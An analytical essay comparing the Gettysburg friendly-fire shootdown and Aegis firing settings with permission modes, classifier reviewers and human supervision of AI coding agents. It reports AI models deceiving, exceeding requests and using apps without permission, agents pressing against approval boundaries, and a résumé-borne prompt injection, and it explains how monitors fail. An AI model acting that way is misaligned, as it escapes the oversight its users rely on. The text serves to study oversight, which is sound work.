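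### The safeguard inside the computer

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the ship's faults in more detail in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO. He was writing by February 2025, long before the Navy released its findings, and relied on people he did not name. The investigators later supported part of his account by listing IFF and the Link 16 position messages among the ship's deficiencies. Other parts still rest only on what his sources told him.

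Eyer writes that while the group was under attack, its ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The final check was encrypted IFF. Aegis automatically sends the challenge before any missile launch and prevents the ship from firing at a target that replies correctly.

Unlike the fire inhibit switch, this safeguard depends on the software, and it blocks a shot only if the reply reaches the computer. If a fault delays the reply, the safeguard doesn't block the shot, and the crew sees the same thing it would see with an enemy missile.

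Eyer says that such a fault existed. In his account, three kinds of message sometimes got stuck in the command and decision computer: encrypted IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the operators who listen for foreign radars. The Navy's engineers had delivered the program with these faults and had not told the crew. A stuck message could make it seem to the crew that an aircraft wasn't transmitting, which may explain why early reports said the lost jet wasn't transmitting on Link 16.

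According to Eyer, two sailors had identified the jet correctly. One got a proper IFF reply from it before the helicopter landed, but when the radar found the jet again after the landing, the crew labeled it an incoming missile. The other recognized the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck. Eyer thinks the captain might not have fired if the sailor had said it aloud. A separate network that pools radar data from several ships could also have identified the jet, but it was out of order and the crew had not reported the fault.

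### Two missiles and almost five minutes

The two airmen in the first jet saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone they too had been looking for. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers later pulled them from the water.

The crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another launch. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it. The Aviationist puts the distance at 100 feet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

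The people who could have prevented or stopped this worked for different commands:

| Who | Command | Part in the event |
|---|---|---|
| The captain | *Gettysburg* | Decided to fire |
| The CIC team | *Gettysburg* | Took the jets for missiles and could not correct the captain's picture |
| The aircrews | The *Truman*'s air wing | Saw the missiles coming; the second crew made mayday calls |
| The group's lawyer | Strike group staff | Noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile |
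| The battle watch captain | Strike group staff, on watch for the admiral | Gave no order to stop for almost five minutes |
| The admiral | Strike group commander | Should have stopped the second shot, according to the investigators |

The battle watch captain's job was to follow the battle for the admiral and to use the admiral's veto under command by negation. Despite the title, he or she was not the captain of any ship and had no part in the decision to fire.

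The lawyer noticed the friendly tracks at 2:25, the same minute as the first launch, so the staff probably learned of the error too late to prevent that shot. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." As quoted, the call identified neither the speaker nor the ship that was firing, so a listener would have needed a moment to work out both. The second launch came at 2:26. Because the published times are exact only to the minute, the staff may have had anywhere from a few seconds to nearly two minutes between the launches. If they had about a minute, an officer who took 20 seconds to decide and 10 to pass the order could have kept the second crew out of danger.

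But the battle watch captain gave no order until about 2:30, when neither missile was still in flight. An earlier "hold fire" would also have directed the cruiser to destroy a missile already in flight. As far as the aircrew's accounts show, the second crew escaped because of the pilot's flying and luck.

TWZ reports that others called to cease fire but were unheard or ignored. Eyer's sources told him that a woman on the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but was not persistent or forceful enough to get through the noise. Somebody apparently spoke up this time, as the captain of the *Sides* did not in 1988, but this did not prevent the shootdown.

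The Navy calls the missing element forceful backup, the duty of team members to challenge a decision they think is wrong. The term puts the burden on the person who objects, but the objection also has to reach someone who can stop the engagement and is willing to believe the crew has made a mistake. At 2:25 that person was listening to two circuits during what looked like a missile attack.

### Whose decision, and in which setting

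The investigators held Hodges responsible. They called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything he could have known, and wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his CIC team could not help him regain awareness. They also said that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

The press accounts of the 152-page investigation do not name the Aegis setting, but they describe each shot as the captain's decision about a particular track, which fits a setting in which a person must act before the ship fires. If the cruiser had been in Auto-Special, investigators would have had an obvious reason to ask why he had activated it with friendly jets returning, and none of the published findings concerns that. The setting was therefore very likely Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM, though there is no way to tell which. The crew also targeted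 the third aircraft without firing, but this is weaker evidence that each shot needed approval, because a crew in Auto-Special could also have stopped a shot.

A human in the loop therefore failed to prevent the shootdown, as on the *Vincennes* in 1988. The *Vincennes* crew misjudged the airliner even though the computer had correct data on it, while the *Gettysburg* crew in 2024 believed a computer that showed friendly jets as unknown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) says investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

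The two cases don't support a simple rule about trust. Telling the *Vincennes* crew to trust the computer more would have saved Flight 655, but the same advice would not have helped the jets in 2024. Both crews needed to know which of their sources was working. The *Gettysburg*'s crew could have known this, because sailors on earlier watches had seen the IFF fail repeatedly.

### Repairs and redactions

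U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, gives three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis.

Navy officials were more open with reporters that day, disclosing the fleet-wide IFF problem and the repairs to Aegis. The repairs had cost over $55 million, and Business Insider prices the lost jet at roughly $60 million. If the Navy knew of some of these faults before December 2024, as Eyer says, it had put off repairs that cost less than the jet.

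The officials also announced 15 initiatives in combat training, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is meant to get the lessons of mishaps into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units. These steps should help crews recognize a faulty IFF picture. They don't obviously give a cruiser more days at sea with its carrier, which depends on having enough ships. Breaking Defense quotes a senior official as saying 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

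This was the most heavily redacted of the four investigations that the Navy released together. The Navy removed names, many of the conclusions and all the disciplinary results. A senior official told reporters that penalties could range from taking away a sailor's watch qualification to proceedings under military law. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the official as adding, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

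Hodges left the ship in January 2025, after a standard two-year tour. Eyer considers Hodges's career over, but points out that the Navy did not dismiss him for cause and takes this as a sign that responsibility spread well beyond the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff accepted some of that responsibility when he signed off on the investigation, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

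The secrecy makes it harder for other navies, and anyone else who supervises automated systems, to learn from the shootdown. They would want to know what the displays showed in the last minute, which setting was active and why the third aircraft was spared. The Navy has a legitimate reason to withhold some of these details, because they would also help an enemy. That reason applies less clearly to the number of officers it disciplined.

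### Are Aegis crews still highly reliable?

Someone who still agrees with Scharre's favorable 2018 judgment of Aegis crews could point to their error rate. If each of the roughly 200 attempted Houthi attacks led to one decision to fire, the *Gettysburg*'s error is one bad episode in 200, since both shots came from the same mistaken picture, compared with two in 11 for Patriot in 2003.

One episode is too little to estimate a rate with any precision. By a standard calculation, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 36, which would be alarming, to one in 8,000, which would be superb. The count also leaves out the thousands of friendly flights that no ship fired on and any near misses that the Navy has not disclosed.

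This count excludes a more recent American loss near Iran, with which the United States went to war in February 2026. According to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the pilot ejected on 4 December after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", so a warship was not responsible.

A defender of the claim can also argue that the Navy learned from the shootdown in the way high-reliability organizations are supposed to. It traced the fault beyond the ship, repaired software across the fleet and changed its training, and a vice admiral acknowledged his own failure in writing.

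The opposing reading starts with the weeks before the shootdown. News of the crew's repeated IFF failures did not reach the people who needed it, including the next watch. Eyer writes that the ship performed in pre-deployment training at a level the Navy would once have failed, but that the Navy certified it because it had too few cruisers to hold one back. Details of the shootdown reached social media months before the official release, and the investigators found that the aircrew, who had nearly died, were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repetition.

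The most damaging evidence is the investigators' finding that the watchstanders failed to apply forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified". The Navy had assessed this habit before the accident and certified that the group had it. Either the certification did not measure the habit, or the group had the habit but failed to apply it under pressure. In both cases, the certificate gave little assurance that the watchstanders would provide forceful backup when it was needed.

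The critics have the better case about this strike group. The evidence about the fleet is thinner, and Scharre's judgment was probably too broad rather than simply wrong. Good habits depend on a particular team having practiced together recently, whatever equipment it uses. The cruiser had the same Aegis system as the crews Scharre admired, but it had spent only seven of 45 days with its carrier, and its crew knew less about which friendly aircraft were due to return.

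The faulty IFF complicates both readings. If the problem existed across the fleet, other crews worked with it under fire without firing on friendly aircraft. Some may have noticed the errors and compensated, as a highly reliable crew would. Others may never have faced a fighter returning unannounced just after a missile attack.

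## Setting an AI agent's limits in advance, 2025–2026

Before a ship meets an enemy, its captain decides how much Aegis may do on its own. Users of AI agents make a similar choice before the agent starts work, usually by picking a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. Aegis captains already work this way, mostly not allowing the computer to fire even though it could on any day of a deployment.

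### The modes on offer

Coding agents, which write and run software, have some of the most detailed modes. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, has six, described in the company's *Permission modes*. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "Accept edits" mode, it can change files in its working folder without asking. In plan mode, it investigates and proposes changes, and normally edits nothing until a person approves the plan. In "Don't ask" mode, it runs what the user has approved beforehand, along with harmless actions such as reading files, and refuses everything else. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. "Bypass permissions" mode turns off nearly all the checks, and Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments.

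OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically access, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for permission. In the standard setup, Codex can edit files and run commands freely inside its workspace but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Users can send those requests to a reviewer agent, or use an option nicknamed "yolo" to remove both the sandbox and the approvals.

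Some agents offer much less choice. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT uses in agent mode.

### Beside the four Aegis settings

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex | Nearest Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each significant action | Manual | Read-only, asking for anything more | Semi-Auto or Auto SM |
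| Listed actions run without approval | Accept edits, don't ask, or the user's own "allow" rules | Free inside the workspace, asking to leave it | Auto-Special, for the listed actions |
| An automated reviewer decides | Auto | Auto-review | None |
| Almost everything runs | Bypass permissions | Full access | Auto-Special with a rule that matches every track |

The two systems match exactly on the most important point, which is what happens when nobody acts. An action that needs approval waits, as in Auto SM, while a listed action goes ahead, as in Auto-Special. Users can also attach "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules to particular actions, much as a crew attaches a setting to each doctrine statement. In Anthropic's system a "deny" rule wins in every mode, while public accounts of Aegis leave the equivalent question open.

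The two Manual settings have little in common beyond the name. An Aegis crew in Manual works out the firing solution itself. Claude Code's Manual setting is closer to Auto SM, because the user approves a command that the agent has already composed. A user who wanted the equivalent of Aegis Manual would have to type the command.

The automated reviewer has no real counterpart on the ship. The nearest is the automatic IFF check that Kevin Eyer described, which runs before each launch. But that check compares codes, while the reviewer, a classifier, has to judge whether a command fits what the user asked for.

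Coding agents also have more time. A ship that waits too long may be hit, so in Auto-Special the missile launches unless the crew stops it. When a coding agent waits, usually the only result is a delay in the work, so designers can treat silence as a refusal. For example, if Claude Code detects a command that would delete the user's entire home folder, the terminal prompt in auto mode shows a two-minute countdown, and the software denies the command if nobody answers. Codex likewise does not run an action if its reviewer times out.

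### Five naval rules, tried on agents

Aegis crews write their own firing rules, while Patriot crews in 2003 had to use the designers' rules. With coding agents, the developer and the organization using the agent can each set some of the limits. Anthropic supplies a long list of actions that its classifier blocks by default, including changes to production systems, mass deletion of cloud storage, and disabling tests that guard security. An administrator can add a description of the organization's trusted systems. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this information. *Running Codex safely* describes the limits OpenAI set for its own use of Codex, including a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

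A company can give this job to something like a doctrine review board, but an individual user has no such board and can't spend months on it. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users set permissions. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, and five others predicted the rules from context. Some systems used formal rules, and some enforced rules without AI, but none fully combined low effort, formal rules and predictable enforcement. Plain-English rules are easy to write, but software has to interpret them, so they are less predictable than formal rules, which fewer people can write.

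Varying the limits by type of action carries over more easily. A captain might put cruise missiles under Auto-Special and aircraft under Auto SM, and both coding agents already treat editing a local file differently from accessing the internet. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, goes further, proposing agents that could query logistics data fairly freely but could only issue alerts and suggestions at the tactical level.

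The weak point is deciding which type an action belongs to. Codex always asks before using an outside tool that labels itself destructive, so the safeguard depends on an honest and accurate label, much as IFF depends on a working transponder. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling agents' use of tools, has the agent declare an intent with each request but does not trust it, because the model supplies it. Human intuition about risk can also mislead. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) recommends classifying tasks by how hard they are for the agent. Search, an Air Force test pilot, gives the example of an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area. That agent may adapt to a strike mission more easily than to the same support mission in an area of another shape.

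The Navy also requires a captain who delegates the activation of weapons doctrine in advance to do so in writing. In *Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser proposes a similar record for computer security teams, with one row per workflow listing the permissions and the accountable person. Many organizations have no such record. In a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites, 41 percent said they used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, and 39 percent said they used it informally, with no policy.

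A limit set as a written rule is also more reliable than one stated in conversation. If a user tells Claude Code in conversation not to publish any changes, the classifier treats that as a prohibition. But it rereads the conversation to find the instruction, and the software may drop the message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic advises adding a "deny" rule for a firm guarantee. Approvals have to be specific, like the Australian warfare officer's permission to give one authorized reply. Telling the agent that it can "force-push", meaning overwrite a project's shared history, does not count as approval unless the user also names the branch.

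Galluch's habit of keeping weapons doctrine inactive for months has carried over least well to AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that developers had to switch auto mode on when it was introduced. It is now the default for most interactive sessions. The difference makes sense because a warship with its doctrine inactive still does most of its peacetime work, while an agent that can't act without approval saves its user much less effort. A bad edit to a file is also usually easy to undo. But the Army's experience with Patriot suggests that people stop thinking about a setting once it becomes normal. A sensible adaptation is to leave automation on for reversible work and grant dangerous permissions only while the agent needs them.

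The last naval rule is to test with real effects disabled, as a crew does when it activates doctrine with the firing key at red. Sandboxes and dry runs, in which software lists its intended changes without making them, do the same for agents. They can be better than the naval test because an agent can do a whole job on a copy of the data. But by the earlier rule of thumb, after 300 independent trials without a harmful action, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that harm occurs in fewer than about one in 100 jobs. An agent that does 50 jobs a night could still cause harm about every other night.

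The tester also has to be sure that the key is actually at red. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) recounts that three of Anthropic's evaluations caused real incidents because a configuration error gave internet access to models that had been told they had none. Plan mode carries a similar risk. If a user starts a terminal session with "bypass permissions" available, Claude Code still tells the model not to edit anything while planning but no longer enforces this, so any edit the model attempts will go through without a prompt. A user who relied on plan mode there would make the same kind of mistake as the tactical director near Baghdad, who readied launchers without realizing that they would fire.

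### A doctrine statement for a database

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its customer database overnight. Its managers write this invented policy:

*Run without asking, unless a person objects, any command that runs between 1 and 5 a.m., changes fewer than 1,000 rows, deletes no table or column, and follows a backup less than 24 hours old. Ask before making any other change.*

One night the agent proposes three commands. They would rebuild an index (a lookup list that speeds up searches), remove a column that appears obsolete, and close unused accounts, as a manager has requested.

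| Condition | Rebuild index | Remove column | Close unused accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 5 a.m. | Met (2:00) | Met (2:10) | Met (2:20) |
| Fewer than 1,000 rows | Met (0) | Not met (80,000) | Met (600) |
| Deletes no table or column | Met | Not met | Met |
| Recent backup | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Runs | Agent asks | Runs |

The policy handles the first two commands well. For the third, the agent takes "unused" to mean that a customer hasn't logged in for a year. It finds 600 such accounts and changes their status to "closed". Most of these customers pay every month for a service that doesn't require them to log in. At 6 a.m. another department's billing program reads the new statuses, cancels the subscriptions and emails the customers. Restoring the backup would bring back the old statuses but not recall the emails.

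The managers were thinking about lost data, so they limited deletions and required a backup. They could also require the agent to ask before changing any field that another program reads. But somebody would first have to know about the billing program, and a trial on a copy of the database would not have revealed it, because no billing program reads the copy.

An automated reviewer might have missed the problem too. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what the tools returned, a reasonable precaution that keeps hostile text in a file from influencing it directly. A reviewer set up this way would have received a request to close unused accounts and a command that closes accounts, but not the payment records that showed the mistake.

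The limit of 1,000 rows also doesn't prevent an agent from splitting a large change into batches, as database engineers often do. An agent that needed to change 5,000 rows could do it in six permitted commands. The managers could fix this by limiting the nightly total. It is harder to detect in general that a series of individually permitted steps is drifting toward a result nobody authorized, and Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* calls this problem unresolved.

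### The objection from open-ended work

The example shows why some people doubt that the naval model suits agents at all. A doctrine statement sorts tracks by a few measured quantities, such as height and speed, which are good evidence of whether a track is a cruise missile. The number of rows that a command changes is much weaker evidence of whether the owner would want the change. The difficulty is this weak evidence rather than the number of possibilities, since tracks also come in endless combinations of height and speed.

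An agent also has to interpret its instructions. The Aegis computer only has to compare numbers with a statement such as "below 300 feet", but the database agent had to decide what "unused" meant. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it.

Davidovic (2026) develops the objection for warfare in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* An agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" might set its own intermediate goals and rearrange them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for a person. Davidovic argues that agents that combine sensor data or manage a battle in this way take over the initiative and interpretation that human judgment requires, and that armed forces cannot justify using them in lethal operations for the foreseeable future. Davidovic acknowledges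 that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. The argument about interpretation also applies to the database. If the agent had asked for approval to "close 600 unused accounts", a manager who saw only that description would probably have agreed.

An agent may also try to get around its limits. OpenAI gives this as a reason for separating the reviewer from the main Codex agent, which is trained to complete the user's task and is therefore under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Public accounts of Aegis do not suggest that its computer is under similar pressure to bypass a doctrine statement.

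OpenAI faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model accessed some apps it had no permission to use.

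OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and held the model back, much as a crew would withdraw a doctrine statement that produced the wrong response with the key at red. But developers can't change how well a model stays within limits as directly as a crew can correct a bad statement by changing a number. A model can go beyond a request by breaking an explicit rule or by reading a vague instruction too broadly, and clearer instructions help only in the second case.

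### Officers who treat agents as subordinates

If an agent interprets its orders, the tactical action officer may be a better model for it than the doctrine statement. Several people with military experience have made similar comparisons, mostly drawing on mission command, in which a leader states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates choose the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) divides mission command into establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress, but questions whether all its principles can apply to machines. In *First contact* (2026), rob137 applies three ideas from time in the British Army's Intelligence Corps to everyday work with AI.

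Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, has gone furthest in practice. As a hobby, he runs dozens of agents on computers in his basement to look for underpriced AI hardware. He argues that officers should command agents, not just use them, and that military orders already contain what agents need, including the commander's intent, criteria for aborting and thresholds for escalation. He would start with units of ten people doing intelligence and cyber work, and would not yet let agents use lethal force.

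Nichols acknowledges that the comparison fails in some respects. A human subordinate answers for how he uses his authority, but an agent has no career to lose, so all the responsibility stays with the commander. Many agents may also share one model and therefore fail together in a way that a thousand soldiers would not. Nichols loses only his own money when his agents fail, and nobody audits him. His experience shows that a careful enthusiast can work this way, but it is weak evidence about a large organization.

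Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the new uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters, objects to aircrews' habit of treating a machine's unexpected behavior as a malfunction. He thinks supervisors should judge such behavior on its merits, because an agent that cuts a corner on patrol may have found a better route. He argues that a force that will not allow this should simply buy remote-controlled drones. But when the aircraft made an inappropriate turn during a test flight, Search immediately ordered it onto a heading that the team had chosen beforehand. He could tolerate surprises because he had a safe alternative ready and was free to use it.

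Nichols trusts his agents partly because he has restricted their tools and built in ways to shut them down. He tells them his intent but does not rely on them to interpret it correctly.

### Limits outside the model

The best reply to the objection is that the most important limits don't have to depend on how the agent interprets them. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete a row, however it understands its instructions. A payment card with a $500 limit will decline any larger charge. Codex's cloud version removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts work, so the agent can't use or leak them.

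These controls resemble the fire inhibit switch, which blocks every launch at once, but they can be more selective. Credentials can grant access to one database table and not another.

Researchers have designed several systems on this principle. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and checks its actions from outside the agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places the check between the agent and the data. The data's owner limits what agents may do with the data, and the rules for a particular agent can only tighten those limits.

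*AgentCap* also checks where the details of a request came from. Under such a rule, an agent paying an invoice could use an account number from the user's instructions but not one that appeared only in an email it had read. This blocks a common kind of fraud without anyone having to judge the agent's motives.

Limits set outside an agent work only if the agent can't change them. Claude Code therefore specially protects its own settings files, and the classifier blocks the agent's attempts to operate the program's controls. Rules that match the wording of a command are weaker than limits on an account, because the agent can often write the command another way. Anthropic warns that its check for dangerous deletions can miss some and does not replace controls in the operating system.

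Even perfect outside enforcement only keeps an agent within what its credentials permit, which can include actions its owner would not approve after thinking about them. This agent's credentials, for example, allowed it to close paying customers' accounts. *Agenra* (2026), a system whose core checks are backed by mathematical proofs, has the same limitation because it cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. It also does not undo actions. The owner can restrict the agent's permissions, but this also prevents useful work.

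*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the gap with a model in which agents hand a task on eight times. If every agent can use whatever authority is available, 48.7 percent of the tasks include an action outside their scope. The figure falls to 3.16 percent if each agent can pass on only authority it already has, and to 0.32 percent if the system also checks every action. But the rate of drift, in which the work gradually departs from its purpose, stays at 34 percent. These results come from a model rather than from working agents, but they illustrate how strict control of authority can leave most of the failures in place.

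An owner who can't predict which permitted actions will be mistakes can still consider how much harm the worst one would do. For a ship in Auto-Special, the worst mistake is shooting down an airliner or a friendly jet, and no limit makes that tolerable. A company can often set limits that keep the worst case minor. If the database itself had limited the agent to 20 account status changes a night, the mistaken cleanup would have closed only 20 accounts, and someone could have phoned those customers in the morning.

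## Watching AI agents at work: attention, training and teams

Limits set in advance can cap the damage an AI agent does, but somebody still has to notice when a permitted action is a mistake. On a warship the watch team does this, while with agents the job usually falls to one user who has other work to do. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well these users do it.

### What users approve

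Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 use it in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Many experienced users are therefore moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

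Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but users who no longer approve each step have few other ways to correct the agent, so interruptions would probably rise even if users paid no more attention. The reasons for interrupting are also mostly mundane. In 32 percent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

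Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who keep the approval prompts approve 97 percent of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

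People who review agents' finished code also approve more of it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 28 percent in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42 percent in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think that the reviewers became habituated, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which could also explain the drop in comments.

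### Planted errors

Experiments avoid this ambiguity because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In the largest one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the result to justify making automated review the default.

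In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

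Some errors can't be seen from the request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later builds a file called report.csv from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine.

Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. People approved 55 percent of the harmful requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, but 24 percent when the prompt quoted the user's original instruction, traced the file's history and stated the combined effect. With the more detailed prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people found the work more demanding. A plain log with the same facts in time order reduced approvals of harmful requests to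 33 percent, so most of the benefit came from having the information. The study was too small to show whether arranging it better helped further.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the agent's assigned tasks. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60 percent of this overreach, compared with 40 percent for people who first wrote standing rules.

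The rules were rarely too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests that came back to them. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers separately, so the groups were not fully random. A captain who puts a doctrine statement in Auto SM likewise postpones the decision to fire, and somebody still has to make it well.

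| Study | What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | Once in a session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A defect that passed the checks | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A request that broke the user's instructions | 6 requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving each action | An action beyond the assigned tasks | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |

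These tasks differ too much to compare closely, but people did worst on the task where the problem was rarest, and it is probably even rarer in everyday use.

### One harmful request in a thousand

In an invented example, an agent sends its user 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user sees a harmful request about once every five working days. If these requests arrive at random, more than a third of working weeks contain none. Over a year of 250 working days, the user receives 50,000 requests, of which about 50 are harmful.

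If the user catches 17 percent of the harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5 percent of the later ones, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, they catch 8 percent overall, stopping four harmful requests in the year and approving 46. Reading every request for 33 seconds might catch more, but it would take an hour and 50 minutes a day to find one harmful request a week, and few people would keep that up. Each request is 99.9 percent likely to be fine, so approving without reading nearly always turns out well, and the user gets almost no practice at refusing. Older research on monitoring found that people miss most when a machine works steadily and they have something else to do, as is the case here.

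Asking the user to approve fewer requests helps more than urging them to concentrate. If the user can identify 180 of the 200 daily requests as safe and let them run, the remaining 20 take 11 minutes to read carefully, and one in 100 of those is harmful. The crew of an Aegis ship sorts tracks for the same reason. But the benefit depends on accurate sorting, because nobody reviews a harmful request that ends up among the 180.

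### What one supervisor lacks

Warships rely on long training, a team with divided duties, a named officer in charge and a duty to object. A person working alone to supervise AI agents can at least have the training.

The evidence suggests that knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with the agent. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Hawley similarly complained that Patriot crews' drills taught them to run the system but not to question it.

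Feedback also seems to help, though perhaps only briefly. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, their success rate on hidden defects rose from 28 to 51 percent, though some of that gain may have come from practice. People fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task just before it had an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that an annual course would not keep people alert.

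In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. For instance, a hidden note in a résumé biased an agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6 percent of participants noticed an attack, and technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted a process they recognized. Over 90 percent of those who perceived the risk said afterwards that the exercise had made them more cautious, but this figure is self-reported and doesn't show how they later behaved.

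A company could adapt the warship's drills by planting fake harmful requests among the real requests, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and telling the user right away whether they caught each one. With one fake a day, the user in the invented example would see six harmful-looking requests a week instead of one. The company would have to make sure approving a fake had no effect.

Dividing the duties is harder because a single developer often runs several agents, whereas the simulated Aegis cruiser had 11 people running air defense with one combat system. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who work this way. Running three sessions at once was most common, and one developer had delegated small tasks across 20. The developers failed to notice when agents were waiting for an answer and forgot which session was doing what.

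Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which one needs attention. In a test with 16 developers, it raised their task completion rate by 63 percent and let them supervise one more agent at peak. It did not significantly improve their sense of control or their reported success in redirecting an agent. As with the Navy's first tactical computers, a better picture let people handle more at once, but the experiment doesn't show that their judgment improved.

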